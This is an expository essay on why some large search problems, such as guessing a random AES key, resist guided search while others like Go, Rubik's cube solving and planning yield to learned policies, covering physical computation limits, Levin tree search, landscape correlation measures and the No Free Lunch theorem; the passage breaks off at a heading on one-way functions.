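# Which Large Search Problems Resemble Guessing a Random Key

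## What unstructured search is and what physics could pay for

A search problem is the task of finding an object that meets a stated condition within a set of candidates, called the search space. For an encrypted file, the candidates are keys, and the right key turns the file back into readable text. For a new drug, the candidates are molecules, and an acceptable one binds to a particular protein without poisoning the patient. A procedure that checks whether a candidate meets the condition is a verifier. Verifiers differ enormously in speed. A processor tests a key in well under a millionth of a second, while a laboratory may need weeks to make a molecule and measure what it does.

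The nominal size of a search is the number of candidates before anyone uses knowledge of the problem to narrow them down. Chess, Go, medicinal chemistry, protein design, mathematical proof and programming all have nominal sizes too large for any computer to work through one by one, and several exceed the number of 256-bit keys. Yet programs play Go better than any person and chemists find drugs, while nobody guesses a random 256-bit key. The difference is structure, meaning any regularity that lets a searcher use past experience or the result of one test to rule out or favour other candidates. In an unstructured search, testing one candidate gives no information about any other, so only trial and error works. Some critics of AI risk have argued that the amount of computation large searches require limits what AI systems could do. Gwern disputes this inference in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

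### A lock with and without clicks

A combination lock with ten dials, each showing a digit from 0 to 9, has 10^10 possible codes. Suppose the lock opens only when all ten digits are right and gives no hint when some of them are. A thief who tries ten zeros and fails has eliminated only that code. The codes that differ from it only in the last digit are still as likely as any other remaining code. In the worst case the thief has to try all 10^10 codes, which would take about 317 years at one per second.

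Now suppose each dial clicks when it reaches the correct digit. The thief turns the first dial until it clicks, which takes at most ten positions, then moves to the next. Ten dials take at most 100 trials, or less than two minutes at the same pace. There are still 10^10 possible codes, but the clicks let the thief search for each digit separately, so the ten choices per dial add up instead of multiplying.

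Coarser feedback still helps a great deal. If the lock clicks only when a pair of neighbouring dials is right, the thief faces five searches of 100 codes each, or at most 500 trials. If it clicks only when a block of five is right, he faces two searches of 100,000, or at most 200,000 trials. With a signal for every block of b digits, where b divides ten, the maximum is (10/b) × 10^b trials. The exponent b is the length of the longest run of digits with no feedback on partly correct guesses.

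Structure can also come from outside the mechanism. Suppose the thief knows that the owner always uses a telephone number from a directory with a million entries. A million trials are now enough, even though the lock never clicks. The nominal size is still 10^10, but the effective size, the number of candidates a given method examines before it finds an acceptable solution, has fallen by a factor of at least ten thousand. Good cryptographic practice prevents this by drawing the key at random.

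### The cost of trial and error

Suppose exactly one of N candidates is right, and each is equally likely to be it. A searcher tests them one at a time, without repeats. The right candidate is equally likely to be at any of the N positions in the testing order, so the average number of tests is (1 + 2 + ... + N)/N = (N + 1)/2, or about N/2. This average is the same for every order, so no choice of order helps. Changing the order partway through does not help either, because a failed test leaves all the remaining candidates equally likely.

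Failed tests bring the searcher little closer to the answer. After m failures, the next test succeeds with probability 1/(N − m), which changes little until m is a large share of N. Someone who can run only a thousandth of the N tests has a one in a thousand chance of success, and if they fail, their only progress is a slightly shorter list of candidates.

A searcher who picks a candidate at random each time, with no memory of earlier picks, needs N tests on average, about twice as many as one who never repeats a candidate. The number of acceptable answers matters more. If K candidates are acceptable, the average without repeats falls to (N + 1)/(K + 1), so the number of tests depends on the ratio of N to K. In a hypothetical space of 10^60 molecules, of which 10^50 were acceptable, a blind search would take about 10^10 tests, which is a heavy load for a laboratory but far fewer than 10^60.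 A key search normally has only one acceptable answer, so its average does not fall in this way.

A quantum computer running Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm can search N possible keys in only about √N steps, which is about 2^128 for a 256-bit key.

### From energy to operations

Whether N/2 tests are too many depends on what the searcher can spend. A physical budget is the number of elementary operations that a stated amount of energy, time or matter could pay for. The usual way to set one starts from a result of Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Before the erasure a memory cell may hold 0 or 1; afterwards it certainly holds 0. The cell has lost entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much. At absolute temperature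 T that means heat of at least kT ln 2. For T = 300 K, roughly room temperature, the bound is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit.

A large power station with an output of one gigawatt produces 3.2 × 10^16 joules in a year, enough for about 10^37 bit erasures. The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or 1.2 × 10^34 joules in a year, enough for about 4 × 10^54 erasures.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher behind most encrypted web traffic, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Even if a machine could test each key with only the energy needed to erase one bit, testing half of the 256-bit keys (5.8 × 10^76 keys) would take the Sun's full output for 1.4 × 10^22 years, a trillion times the age of the universe. Converting the Sun's whole mass into energy would supply about a billionth of what the search requires.

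For 128-bit keys the same argument is much weaker than its popular versions suggest. Half of those keys number 1.7 × 10^38, and one erasure for each would take about 15 gigawatt-years at Landauer's bound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing, estimates in its *AI data centers* pages that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, which could supply the energy for those erasures in about a year. AES-128 remains out of reach because testing a key takes far more energy than one erasure at the bound. NIST, the US standards institute, has estimated that an exhaustive search would take 2^143 logic gates, or some 33,000 per key, and real gates use far more energy than the bound.

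Landauer's bound also applies only to erasure. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle carry out any computation reversibly and erase almost nothing, though no one has built such a machine at a useful scale. The bound also falls with temperature. At 3 K it is a hundredth of its room-temperature value, provided that the surroundings are that cold and no refrigerator is needed. The erasure budgets therefore describe conventional computers rather than the limits of what physics allows.

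Seth Lloyd, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set a looser limit in 2002 that does not depend on erasure. He counted elementary operations, steps in which a physical system moves between two states that a measurement could distinguish with certainty. Under quantum mechanics, a system of energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ such steps per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd calculated from the energy of the observable universe and the time since the Big Bang that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations, which is 10^43 times the number of 256-bit keys. His limit therefore does not rule out counting to 2^256, but a codebreaker could collect only a negligible fraction of the universe's energy.

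Existing machines can do far less than physics would allow. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s through 2025, the H100 being the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI processor in 2023 and 2024. Each H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so together they could perform 4 × 10^22 operations a second, or 1.3 × 10^30 in a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, the count includes chips that have been delivered but may not be running, and performance on real work can fall well short of the specification. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity grew 2.6 times over twelve months, so the total in late 2026 is probably more than double the 2025 figure.

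These chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound requires. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a power requirement of over 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents. That works out at about 3 × 10^-13 joules per operation, a hundred million times the minimum for erasing one bit. The real gap is smaller, since a single 8-bit operation erases many bits.

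Even if every operation on every chip sold through 2025 tested one key, finding a 128-bit key would take about 135 million years on average. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 2.6-fold annual increase in computing offsets 1.4 bits a year. Twenty years of that growth would cut the average to about a year, still on the unrealistic assumption of one operation per key. Going from 128 to 256 bits would require more than ninety further years of such growth, and Landauer's bound would stop conventional machines long before then.

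### Positions, games and candidates

Comparing these budgets with the sizes of search problems requires knowing what each size counts. Popular accounts of board games regularly confuse three quantities.

Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, computed the exact number of legal positions, or arrangements of stones, on the standard 19 × 19 board. There are about 2.1 × 10^170, a little over 1 per cent of the 3^361 ways to leave each point empty or put a black or white stone on it.

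A game is a sequence of positions, and there are vastly more games than positions because moves can come in so many orders. With about 250 choices a turn for 150 turns, Go has roughly 10^360 games of ordinary length. The rules also allow much longer games, and including them brings the total to more than a googolplex, a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros, as the American Go E-Journal (2016) reported from Tromp's later work. In the mailing-list thread *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (Jasiek, 2016), Tromp remarked that the number is too long to write down in the known universe.

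Finding perfect play in Go takes less work than the number of possible games suggests, because many games pass through the same position and a program can store its result for a position instead of working it out again. (Some rule sets complicate this slightly by forbidding players to repeat an earlier position, which makes the legal moves depend on the moves already played.) Robert Jasiek, a Go player and rules expert, therefore overstated the work when he argued in that exchange that the number of games is the true complexity of Go, since nobody knows a shortcut to perfect play. More convincingly, he distinguishes both counts from the computational complexity of Go on boards of any size, which describes how the required computation grows with the board and can't be expressed by a single number for the 19 × 19 board.

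For chess, the commonly quoted counts are 10^120 games, which Claude Shannon estimated in 1950, and about 4.8 × 10^44 positions. Go Magic's *Infinity on the Tip of Your Finger* gives both numbers but wrongly attributes the difference to illegal moves, when the numbers count different things. In Go, a player has at most 361 points to choose from, and a pass, but Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* presents the game's 10^170 positions as its number of "possible moves".

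That last figure is the number of candidates when the problem is to choose a move. When the problem is to find a complete strategy, each candidate is a table that lists a move for every position. With some 30 moves available in each of 4.8 × 10^44 chess positions, there are around 10 to the power 7 × 10^44 such tables. The nominal size of the same game can therefore be about 30 or this far larger number, so it means little unless the candidates are specified.

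### The budgets and the sizes together

Keys, molecules and proteins are candidates in the ordinary sense. The number of drug-like molecules is by far the least certain of these counts. Bohacek, McMartin and Guida estimated about 10^60 in 1996, and Polishchuk, Madzhidov and Varnek estimated about 10^33 in 2013. A protein of 100 residues is a chain of 100 amino acids, each one of 20 standard kinds, so there are 20^100 possible sequences. The number of shapes that one given 100-unit chain could fold into is a separate count, which depends on how many positions each link can take.

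The table lists budgets and nominal sizes in a single order, from smallest to largest.

| Quantity | Budget or size | Number | Source and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips sold through 2025, running for a year | Budget | 1.3 × 10^30 operations | Epoch AI for the stock; about 1.5 times either way, at peak speed |
| One gigawatt for a year | Budget | 1.1 × 10^37 erasures | Landauer's bound at 300 K; conventional computers only |
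| AES-128 keys | Size | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2^128, exact |
| Chess positions | Size | 4.8 × 10^44 | Tromp's estimate from random samples; within about 1 per cent |
| Shapes of a 100-unit chain | Size | 5 × 10^47 | 3^100, assuming three positions per link; ten would give 10^100 |
| The Sun's output for a year | Budget | 4 × 10^54 erasures | Landauer's bound at 300 K; conventional computers only |
| Drug-like molecules | Size | 10^60 | Bohacek and colleagues; 10^33 according to Polishchuk and colleagues |
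| AES-256 keys | Size | 1.2 × 10^77 | 2^256, exact |
| Observable universe since the Big Bang | Budget | 10^120 operations | Lloyd; order of magnitude |
| Proteins of 100 residues | Size | 1.3 × 10^130 | 20^100, exact for the 20 standard amino acids |
| Go positions | Size | 2.1 × 10^170 | Tromp and Farnebäck; exact |

The comparison overstates how many candidates each budget could test, because the budgets count single operations or erasures and testing one candidate takes at least thousands. Even at one operation per candidate, exhaustive search would be infeasible at the bottom of the table, where the number of Go positions is 10^50 times Lloyd's limit.

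The order of the rows has little to do with which problems people can solve. Nobody has a practical way to find a random AES-128 key, even though AES-128 has the smallest nominal size in the table if we use Bohacek's figure for molecules. Go has the largest, yet programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. Winning at Go does not require perfect play, so the two tasks differ in what counts as success as well as in structure.

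### State-space size and difficulty

Alex Irpan (2016) objected to inferring a problem's difficulty from the size of its state space, the set of all positions, though he did not mind analogies for large numbers. He made the point in a short blog post soon after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. News stories of the time explained the difficulty of Go by comparing its number of positions with the number of atoms in the universe, about 10^80. Peter Norvig (2016) points out in *On the (Small) Number of Atoms in the Universe* that this number is itself too small for some of the comparisons people make with it.

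He concedes that the record of game programs seems at first to support the slide. Checkers and backgammon have up to about 10^20 positions each, chess about 10^43 by the older estimate he uses, and Go 10^170. Programs reached the top level in order of size, at checkers and backgammon in the early 1990s, at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016.

His counterexample is the subtraction game. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever cannot move loses. A player who faces a multiple of three loses against correct play, because the opponent can answer one stone with two and two with one, removing three stones each round until the player faces an empty pile. The pile can be any size, so the game has infinitely many states. But only the remainder after division by three matters, so a program needs to distinguish just three cases.

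Irpan argues that a game's difficulty for a program depends on how well its states "generalize to each other" and whether simple rules of thumb work across many of them. By his figures, a computer that examines a billion chess positions has seen a share of the total equivalent to one molecule in 100 million litres of water. If chess had 10^120 positions, the share would be even smaller, but he thinks this would hardly matter because the program would rely on generalisation in either case.

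A toy game with a perfect rule shows only that a large game need not be hard, and Irpan does not claim to have measured generalisation in chess or Go. His argument also has limits at two extremes. For small games, size determines whether a machine can feasibly list every state. In unstructured search, what is learned about one state does not generalise to any other, and the search takes N/2 guesses on average whatever the searcher does, so size determines difficulty. Chess and Go lie between these extremes, and Irpan explains the gap between the two games by how hard their positions are to evaluate. Counting each side's pieces works surprisingly well for judging a chess position. Go had no comparable rule of thumb, because moving a single stone can change who is winning, and programmers found it very hard to make a computer recognise why that stone mattered.

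## Measuring how large a search is once it is guided

In Irpan's argument, difficulty depends on how well the states of a problem generalise to one another, but he gives no way to measure this. Researchers have several measures, and the right one depends on how the searcher works. A puzzle solver or a theorem prover builds its answer step by step, using a policy, which is a rule (often a trained neural network) that assigns a probability to each possible next step. The useful measure here is the probability the policy assigns to the right steps. A chemist who modifies a finished molecule and tests it again relies on similar molecules behaving similarly, so the useful measure is the correlation between the scores of neighbouring candidates.

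### Levin tree search

The sequences of steps a searcher could take form a tree. The root is the starting position, and each node represents one sequence of steps, whose length is the node's depth d. Expanding a node means generating every node one step beyond it. The probability of a node n, written π(n), is the product of the probabilities the policy assigns to the steps leading to it.

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, proposed expanding nodes in increasing order of depth divided by probability, d(n)/π(n). They called the procedure Levin tree search, after a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for searching over programs. (Their version adds 1 to the depth. A 2023 follow-up drops the 1, and so do the formulas below.)

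A search that always takes the most probable node may never find a solution. Suppose the root has two branches, each with probability 1/2. The left branch is an endless chain with no further choices, so every node on it has probability 1/2. The right branch splits in two at every step, so its nodes have probability 1/4 at depth 2 and less further down. The search follows the chain forever and never reaches a solution at depth 2 on the right. If it instead takes the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability, the ratio grows along the chain, and the search eventually switches to the right branch.

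The method also comes with a guarantee. Let n* be the solution with the lowest ratio, and let c = d(n*)/π(n*). Every node that the search expands before n* has a ratio of at most c. These nodes form a smaller tree, and each of them lies on the path from the root to one of that tree's leaves. A leaf at depth d has d nodes on its path besides the root, so the smaller tree contains at most 1 plus the sum of its leaves' depths. Each leaf's depth is at most c times its probability. The leaves' probabilities add up to at most 1, because a node only divides its own probability among its children. The depths therefore add up to at most c, and

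expansions ≤ 1 + d(n*)/π(n*).

Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, proved a limit in the other direction. If A is the largest number of choices at any node, and D is a weighted average depth (a harmonic mean) of the nodes just outside the searched region, then the number of nodes with a ratio of at most c is at least

(c/D − 1)/(A − 1).

The upper bound is therefore too high by a factor of at most about D(A − 1). For a solution ten steps deep in a tree with two equally likely choices per step, the formulas give a minimum of 930 nodes and a maximum of 10,241. The search actually expands between 1,024 and 2,047.

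No other algorithm can beat this bound by much on every problem. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis (2021) consider a tree whose root leads to several unbranching chains. They let an arbitrary algorithm run for a while, then place the solution just beyond the last node it examined on the chain where depth divided by probability is lowest. By that point the algorithm has done about d/π work. On particular problems, a search can do far better with an evaluation function, which estimates how promising an unfinished candidate is. In their example of a binary tree with an uninformative policy, a perfect evaluation function cuts the search from exponentially many nodes to the d + 1 on the solution's path, but they warn that a poor one can make the bound worse.

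The guarantee uses only the single best solution, so it ignores the others when there are many. For that case, Orseau and colleagues analyse a cruder-looking method that samples whole sequences from the policy. Its expected number of expansions is at most the depth limit divided by the combined probability of all solutions within that limit. If the limit is 40 and there are a thousand solutions at that depth, each with probability one in a million, the bound is 40 million expansions for Levin tree search and 40,000 for sampling.

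### Forty steps with a hundred choices

Suppose a solution takes 40 steps and the searcher has 100 choices at each. The nominal size of the search is 100^40, or 10^80. A uniform policy gives each choice a probability of 0.01 and leaves most of the tree to search. The table shows how the size of the search changes as the probability of the right step rises.

| Probability of each right step | Probability of the solution | Bound on expansions | Effective branching factor |
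|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10^-40 | 4 × 10^41 | 10.9 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10^-13 | 4 × 10^13 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.015 | 2,700 | 1.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 60 | 1.02 |

Raising the step probability from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles it but cuts the bound by a factor of 16 billion. Longer solutions raise the bound just as sharply. At 0.9 per step, a 400-step solution would have a bound of about 8 × 10^20.

If the policy never gives any step a probability above 0.5, the lower bound is 10^10 nodes with a ratio no higher than the solution's, so the search in the second row must be large. For the 0.9 row, the lower bound is less than one node, which doesn't rule out a small search.

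The last column restates the bound as an effective branching factor. This is the number b for which a uniform tree with b choices per step, searched completely to depth d, would contain the same number N of nodes:

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d.

The effective branching factor lets us compare searches of different lengths, and we can compute it from a measured search. Orseau and colleagues trained a policy for the Rubik's cube, which offers 12 quarter turns at every step. On 1,000 scrambled cubes, their program expanded 498 nodes on average and found solutions of about 82 turns, giving an effective branching factor of 1.04. An earlier program, DeepCubeA, needed about 600,000 expansions, but its solutions averaged 21.5 turns because its designers wanted nearly the shortest ones. This gives a factor of about 1.8. The factor depends on the search method and the standard of success, so there is no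 single value for the cube.

Intermediate goals help for the same reason that clicks help the thief with the combination lock. In the 0.5 row, if the searcher can tell after every tenth step whether all the steps so far are right, the problem splits into four searches of ten steps. Each has a bound of 10 × 2^10 expansions, so the total bound is about 41,000 instead of 4 × 10^13. In 2024, Orseau, Hutter and Lelis built a version of Levin tree search that divides its effort among searches starting from different nodes, and *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) continues that work. In *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025), the program learns the intermediate goals.

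### Random keys and uneven guesses

A 256-bit key is also a path through a tree, with 256 steps and two choices at each. Each bit of a random key is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so if a policy gives the value 1 a probability of p at every step, the mean of 1/π over all keys is [1/(2p(1 − p))]^256. This is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 2^256, or about 10^77. At p = 0.9 it is about 10^191, because the policy finds keys with mostly 1s sooner but takes so much longer to find the others that the mean rises.

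That calculation describes the bound rather than the actual number of tests, since a search that avoids repeats can't test more keys than exist. A policy only sets the order in which the search tests keys, and in any order it tests about half of them on average to find a random key.

If people choose keys unevenly, order does matter. The best strategy is to try candidates from most to least probable. With probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_N, the expected number of guesses is

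E = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + N·p_N.

The average number of trials can be large even when a search often ends quickly. Take the ten-dial lock again, and suppose the owner used one of a million telephone numbers with probability 1/2 and otherwise picked a random code from the rest. A thief who tries those numbers first has an even chance of success within a million trials. Yet the expected number of trials is about 2.5 billion, half that of a blind search, because the other half of the cases take about 5 billion trials on average.

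Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits, has a related weakness, because on its own it sets a lower limit on the average number of guesses but no matching upper limit. James Massey proved in 1994 that this average is at least 2^H/4 + 1 when the entropy H is 2 bits or more. For the lock, this lower limit is 50 million, a fiftieth of the true average. Anyone judging a password's strength should therefore consider the chance that a given number of guesses will succeed, as well as the average number needed.

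### Learned search control

Orseau and colleagues train their policy in a loop. The program attempts many problems with a limit on expansions, adjusts the policy to reduce the sum of d/π over the problems it has solved, and tries again with the improved policy and, if necessary, a higher limit. The loop can start only if the untrained program solves some of the problems, and it helps only if the solutions resemble each other. Neither condition holds for random keys. Researchers can also count the nodes a search expands. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) tracks the median count during training to see whether the search is becoming more focused.

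A language model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, so it can serve as a policy without further training. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026) used one this way in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, where each step is a short piece of reasoning. Levin tree search selects which partial solution to continue, and the model writes up to three possible next steps for it. On a test of logical deduction, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 70 per cent accuracy with this method and 49 per cent with depth-first search, which follows one line to its end before trying another. On block-stacking puzzles, its accuracy fell from 33 per cent for two-step problems to 6.5 per cent for twelve-step ones.

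These are small models with a deliberately tight budget, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's strongest systems. The form of the guarantee is more widely relevant. It covers only the steps the model wrote down, and it limits the work needed to reach some final answer, which may be wrong. If the right step is not among the three samples, searching them will not find it.

Sampling matters even more when there are many choices. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) concerns a vehicle that recharges devices in the field. The vehicle has about 1,125 possible next stops, and the planner examines 32 of them. A uniform sample of 32 has only a 2.8 per cent chance of including any particular stop, so the planner depends on learned proposals. Searching ahead among those proposals brought no measurable benefit with a budget of 32 simulated moves, and a small benefit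 starting at 128.

In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a set of rules for each type of planning problem, such as loading a ferry or pushing boxes around a warehouse. Most rules apply without search, but special rules mark the points where the program must try several options and may have to backtrack. If there are at most k such choices along any path, with at most B options each, the program explores at most 1 + B + … + B^k sequences of choices. This count excludes steps where the rules already determine what to do.

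Their program solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, while the best of three conventional planners solved 1,398. The advantage came entirely from problem types whose rules contain no choices, where the program solved 1,486 of 1,500 and the planner solved 1,117. On the types that still required choices, the program solved 223 of 390 and the planner solved 281. In effect, the language model had found methods that solve the easier types without search.

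The number of choices also poorly predicts how much work a search takes. In the game Snake, the program solved 23 of 30 problems, even though some solutions involved as many as 11,530 choices. With up to 15 options at each choice, the formula gives more than 10^13,000 possible sequences, but most of the choices must have turned out well on the first or second attempt. In a logistics puzzle called Nomystery, the program solved only one of 30 problems, and that solution involved just 28 choices.

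### Correlation between neighbouring candidates

For a searcher who alters complete candidates, the relevant object is a landscape: the candidates, the steps that connect neighbours, and the score of each candidate. If neighbours have similar scores, a good candidate is a sign that better ones may be near. Edward Weinberger proposed in 1990 to measure this with a random walk. The walker moves to a random neighbour at each step and records the scores f₁, f₂, and so on. With μ as their mean and σ² as their variance, the autocorrelation at a separation of s steps is

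r(s) = average of (f_t − μ)(f_{t+s} − μ), divided by σ².

A value of r(1) near 1 means one step barely changes the score, and a value near 0 means the searcher cannot use a candidate's score to predict its neighbours' scores.

Smoothness is of little use if the slopes lead away from the answer. Terry Jones and Stephanie Forrest therefore proposed fitness-distance correlation in 1995. It is the ordinary correlation between a candidate's score f and its distance δ from the best candidate:

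FDC = average of (f − μ_f)(δ − μ_δ), divided by σ_f σ_δ.

When higher scores are better, the ideal value is −1, because the score then rises steadily as the searcher approaches the best candidate. As a rule of thumb, Jones and Forrest treated problems with values above 0.15 as misleading and those with values between −0.15 and 0.15 as difficult.

Both measures are easy to calculate for a hidden ten-bit key, where each step flips one bit and the distance is the number of wrong bits. The values below are averages over all 1,024 candidates.

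| Score of a candidate | r(1) | FDC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of right bits | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 1 for the key, 0 for everything else | −0.001 | −0.10 |
| Number of wrong bits, but 11 for the key | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The first row is the lock that clicks, and the second is the silent lock. The third landscape is nearly as smooth as the first, but a searcher who follows its slopes ends up at the candidate with every bit wrong, which autocorrelation alone does not reveal.

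### The NK model

In the 1980s, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman devised a family of landscapes that runs from smooth to random as one parameter, K, increases. A candidate has N parts, each in state 0 or 1. Each part's contribution depends on its own state and the states of K other parts, and is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each of the 2^(K+1) combinations of those states. The candidate's score is the average of the N contributions.

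With K = 0 the parts are independent. The searcher can set each to its better state separately, and the landscape has a single peak. With K = N − 1 every change redraws all the contributions, so neighbouring scores are unrelated. (Physicists study a similar model as the random energy model.) In between, flipping one part redraws K + 1 contributions on average, and the correlation between neighbours, taken over many such landscapes, is

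1 − (K + 1)/N.

For N = 10 this gives 0.9 at K = 0, 0.5 at K = 4 and 0 at K = 9. A walk on a single landscape with K = 0 gives 0.8, as in the first row of the table, because its scores are measured against that landscape's own mean.

At K = N − 1, a candidate and its N neighbours have unrelated scores, so each of the N + 1 is equally likely to score highest. The expected number of local peaks, candidates that no single change improves, is therefore 2^N/(N + 1). For N = 10 that is about 93 peaks among 1,024 candidates, so a searcher who only accepts improvements will usually stop at a peak that is not the best candidate.

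### How the measures mislead

All these numbers depend on what counts as a neighbour. Suppose the task is to find a whole number between 0 and 1,023, and closer guesses score higher. If a step adds or subtracts 1, the landscape slopes smoothly up to the target. If a step instead flips one bit of the number in binary, the task and scores stay the same, but 511 and 512 are now as far apart as possible because they differ in all ten bits.

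A random sample can also miss the few candidates that matter. For example, a function might score strings of 100 bits by their number of 0s, except that strings made of i 1s followed by 0s score 100 + i. These exceptions form a narrow ridge that rises from all 0s to all 1s, the best string. Quick, Rayward-Smith and Smith studied functions of this type in 1998. The ridge holds 101 of about 10^30 strings, and fitness-distance correlation is almost exactly +1, the worst possible value. Yet a searcher who flips one bit at a time and accepts any improvement climbs to all 0s, or meets the ridge on the way, and then follows it to the top. This takes at most 200 improving steps and 20,000 tests.

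NK landscapes can also look harder to search than they are. Weinberger showed in 1996 that if each part depends only on the K parts next to it in a row, a method that works along the row and stores partial results finds the best candidate in roughly 2^K × N steps. For small K this is fast, even if the landscape has many peaks where a search that changes one part at a time would get stuck.

A problem can have structure that leaves no statistical trace. For example, a 128-bit string could be scored by encrypting it with AES under a publicly known key and counting the 1s in the result. Changing one bit of the string scrambles the whole output, so neighbouring scores look unrelated and both correlations are close to zero. But anyone who knows how the score works can find the best string with a single operation, by decrypting the all-1s block. A low correlation is evidence about one representation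 of a problem, and there may be a better representation that nobody has found.

Learned search offers less artificial cases. Orseau and colleagues compared two policies on the 24-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 5 × 5 grid. Both used Levin tree search and the same 50,000 training problems. One policy, a neural network, solved fewer than 1 per cent of the test puzzles. The other, which multiplies the predictions of many small pattern tables so that any one table can rule out a move, solved all of them with about 5,700 expansions each. Drexler and colleagues found that when their rules could no longer refer to relations among three or more objects, the language model added choice points to four problem types that had needed none, so problems that had been solved by direct calculation now required search.

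### The No Free Lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem in 1997 that seems to make all this guidance pointless. Let X be a finite set of candidates and Y a finite set of possible scores. A search algorithm is any rule that picks the next untested candidate on the basis of the candidates tested so far and their scores. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of tests m, and any sequence of scores y₁, …, y_m,

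Σ_f P(y₁, …, y_m | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y₁, …, y_m | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over every function f that assigns a score in Y to each candidate in X. Averaged over all these functions, every algorithm is equally likely to see any given sequence of scores, and so every algorithm performs equally well by any measure based on the scores.

The proof is by counting. For a given deterministic algorithm, a sequence of m scores determines which m candidates the algorithm tests and the function's value at each. The function can take any value in Y at the other |X| − m candidates, so exactly |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce that sequence, whatever the algorithm. For example, with three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight functions. Any deterministic algorithm finds its first 1 on the first test for four of them, on the second for two and on the third for one. The remaining function has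 no 1. Randomised algorithms are mixtures of deterministic ones, so the result holds for them too.

Giving every function equal weight is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently at random. The theorem therefore assumes that one score carries no information about another, which is the definition of unstructured search. Real problems do not look like a sample from that distribution. There are 2^(2^256) ways to label every 256-bit string as acceptable or not, but programs of up to a terabyte can express fewer than 2^(10^13) of them. Any problem with a working verifier of that size belongs to this tiny fraction, and we can learn almost nothing about it from an average over all functions. The theorem also counts only tests, so it leaves out what a searcher can gain by reading the verifier's code, as in the AES example.

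Schumacher, Vose and Whitley identified in 2001 exactly which sets of functions No Free Lunch covers. All algorithms perform equally over a set, with each function weighted equally, if and only if shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always produces another function in the set. Protein design fails this condition, because shuffling the measured activities among all sequences would give a table that no chemistry could produce. The set of functions that give 1 to a single key and 0 to all others meets it, because a shuffle only moves the 1 to a different key. No Free Lunch therefore holds exactly for a random key when the searcher can only test guesses.

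## Why the search for keys and hash preimages cannot be guided

The AES algorithm is public and only the key is secret, so the No Free Lunch theorem does not protect it. Its designers had to make sure that studying the algorithm would give an attacker almost no advantage over testing keys. A problem is key-like if no known method does much better than unstructured search, whether the problem was designed that way or occurs naturally.

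To test an AES key, the attacker usually encrypts a 128-bit block under it and compares the result with the block's known ciphertext. With 128-bit keys, one block is not quite enough to identify the right key. A wrong key passes with probability 2^-128, and there are almost 2^128 wrong keys, so about one of them passes by chance. The attacker can rule it out by testing a second block.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a digest of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Preimage search looks for a message with a given digest. Many messages qualify, but each trial succeeds with probability 2^-n for an n-bit digest, so the search takes 2^n trials on average. A collision, which is any two messages with the same digest, is much easier to find. Among q messages there are about q²/2 pairs, so finding a collision takes roughly 2^(n/2) messages. For a 160-bit digest, that means about 2^80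 trials instead of 2^160.

### Rounds of mixing

AES-128 encrypts a block in ten rounds. In each round it replaces every byte using a fixed table, rearranges the sixteen bytes, combines them in groups of four (except in the last round) and adds material from the key. If one input byte changes, four bytes differ after one round and all sixteen after two. Further rounds make the relation between input and output harder to describe.

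Flipping one bit of the key or the input flips each output bit with a probability of about one half. Horst Feistel, a cryptographer at IBM, named this the avalanche effect in 1973. In AES, 64 of the 128 output bits flip on average, and between 53 and 75 flip about 95 per cent of the time. A key with one wrong bit therefore produces output as far from the right ciphertext as a key with 64 wrong bits does, so a searcher cannot tell how close a wrong key is to the right one by counting matching ciphertext bits.

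A cipher can have avalanche, meaning that flipping one key bit changes about half the output bits, and still be easy to break. Suppose each of 128 output bits were 1 exactly when an odd number of bits in its own random half of the key were 1. This cipher would have avalanche, but its output would give 128 linear equations in 128 unknown key bits, which a computer can solve in about two million steps. AES prevents this by using a lookup table that no linear equation describes.

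### One-way functions

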